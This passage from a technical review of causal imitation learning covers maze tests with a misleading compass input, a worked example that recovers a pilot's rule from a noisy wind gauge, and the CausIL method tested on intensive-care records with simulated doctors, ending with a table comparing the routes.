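Leaving out the compass discards useful information when it is mostly reliable. With the wind's effect on the compass reduced to 15 per cent, SQIL with all inputs reached the goal of the medium maze in 80 per cent of runs, close to the causal version's 87 per cent. GAIL, an older method that trains a network to tell the learner from the expert, did slightly better with the compass than without it. When the wind's effect was 50 per cent, SQIL with all inputs again never reached the goal. Tests in the training wind do not reveal the problem, because learners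 with and without the compass earn similar rewards there.

The maze results are a limited test of the theory. The researchers built the mazes from the causal graph, so the graph was bound to be correct. The expert also uses the robot's orientation, which the learner lacks, so the exact condition for imitation does not hold. The success on the mazes is evidence that leaving out a misleading input works in practice, even where the theorem does not guarantee it. If the graph is wrong, for example because it lacks an arrow from a hidden cause to the action, the procedure can select unsafe inputs, and the error may not be detectable from the recordings.

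### A noisy measurement of the hidden cause

Sometimes the logger stores a rough measurement of the hidden cause, called a proxy. Adding this proxy to the learner's inputs removes only part of the bias.

Take the running example without the tugs, again with autoregressive wind and ρ = 0.8. Suppose a cheap wind gauge gives a reading g(t−1), equal to the previous disturbance plus an error of the same variance, 2. Regressing the action on the position and the reading gives

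a(t) ≈ −0.11 s(t) + 0.08 g(t−1).

The slope on the position was −0.07 without the gauge. Because the gauge reading is so noisy, the regression still uses the position as a proxy for the wind.

The previous state can correct for the gauge's errors. It is related to the previous disturbance but not to those errors, so it can serve as an instrument for the reading. The learner looks for weights p and q such that the errors of p s(t) + q g(t−1) have no covariance with s(t) or s(t−1):

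6.22 p + 3.33 q = −0.44

5.78 p + 2.67 q = −0.76.

The solution is p = −0.5, which is the pilot's rule, and q = 0.8, which is the wind's persistence. The gauge readings have mean zero, so averaging over them leaves −0.5 s. With 100 flights, the standard error of p is about 0.17. The past state and the gauge together recover the rule, although the past state alone could not separate the pilot's effect from this wind's and the gauge alone hardly helped.

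Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, develop this idea into a method called CausIL, unrelated to the code that Swamy and colleagues released under the same name. The expert acts on the current state S(t) and a hidden variable U(t−1), and W(t−1) is a noisy measurement of that variable. For each possible action, the method finds a function h that satisfies

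E[1 if the expert took the action, otherwise 0, minus h(W(t−1), S(t)) | S(t−1), S(t)] = 0.

Averaging h over all recorded measurements gives the probability that the expert would take a given action if placed in a given state. The learner takes the most probable action. When all the variables are categorical, the calculation reduces to inverting a matrix of how often each measurement follows each previous state. For continuous variables, CausIL solves a game like AGMM's, using functions defined by kernels, and the solution has a closed form.

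The method does not need additive noise, but it has four other requirements. The previous state can affect the action only through the current state and the hidden variable. The measurement can depend only on the hidden variable, which rules out a wind gauge that also responds to the craft's position. The previous state and the measurement must both carry enough information about the hidden variable. The hidden variable must also account for all the confounding. With the original two-step gusts, a gauge of the total disturbance would not be enough, because the previous state helps show which part of that disturbance is still blowing. The two equations would then give a slope of −0.79.

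### Intensive-care data with simulated doctors

Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on hourly records from intensive-care patients, released for a 2019 contest on the early detection of sepsis. The state is the patient's vital signs, and the hidden variable is blood lactate, a sign of how severe the illness is, divided into two levels. The records do not include the doctors' treatments, so Bo and Ghassami simulated a doctor who chooses one of three levels of support based on the vital signs and the previous lactate level. They also simulated the noisy proxy measurements, so the expert's rule and the proxy satisfy the assumptions by design.

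The experiments compared CausIL with cloning from the vital signs alone and with cloning that also uses the previous vital signs and the noisy measurement. When one test reversed the relationship between lactate and its measurement, cloning with the measurement got much worse, while CausIL stayed stable. This is expected because CausIL uses the measurement only in training. The more informative comparison is with cloning from the vital signs alone, which also acts without the measurement.

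Another test used only observations with lactate in the top 10 per cent, from patients who had spent at least 12 hours in intensive care. CausIL again had the lowest error, though the results appear only in graphs. The theory does not explain this result. CausIL's target averages over the hidden variable's distribution in the population. Bo and Ghassami show that the target is stable as long as this distribution stays the same, but selecting patients by lactate changes it.

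When nothing changes between training and testing, CausIL should have no advantage. Bo and Ghassami themselves prove that, given enough data, cloning from the vital signs has the lowest error of any policy that uses only those signs.

### How the routes compare

The routes need different information, and they return different things.

| Route | What the log must contain besides states and actions | What the user must know or assume | What the learner gets |
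|---|---|---|---|
| Past state as instrument | Nothing | How long the noise lasts, and that it is additive | The expert's intended action |
| Outside shock as instrument | The shock | The expert does not react to the shock itself; the noise is additive | The expert's intended action |
| Instrument for the action | The instrument, and the outcomes | The instrument affects outcomes only through the action | The best action for a given reward |
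| Dynamic choice models | An instrument, and the choices of many people or firms | People optimise; how they weigh the future | Their costs, or a range for them |
| Causal graph | Nothing | The whole graph | A policy that earns as much as the expert |
| Proxy | A noisy measurement of the hidden cause | The measurement depends only on that cause | The expert's most likely action if placed in the state |

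None of the studies in this section compares these routes on the same task. Tagor and colleagues tested no instrumental method, and Bo and Ghassami compared their method only with cloning. The papers on past states compare instrumental methods with cloning and with each other. In the appendix to their maze paper, Tagor and colleagues say the graphical and instrumental approaches complement each other, because the first requires a known graph and the second requires additive or short-lived noise.

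The existing benchmarks would not allow a fair comparison. In the mazes, the wind pushes the robot and deflects the compass but does not alter the recorded joint commands, so an instrument would have no noise in the actions to remove. In the 2022 tasks of Swamy and colleagues, the expert used every recorded input, so a causal graph would give no reason to drop any of them, and the method would reduce to ordinary behavioral cloning.
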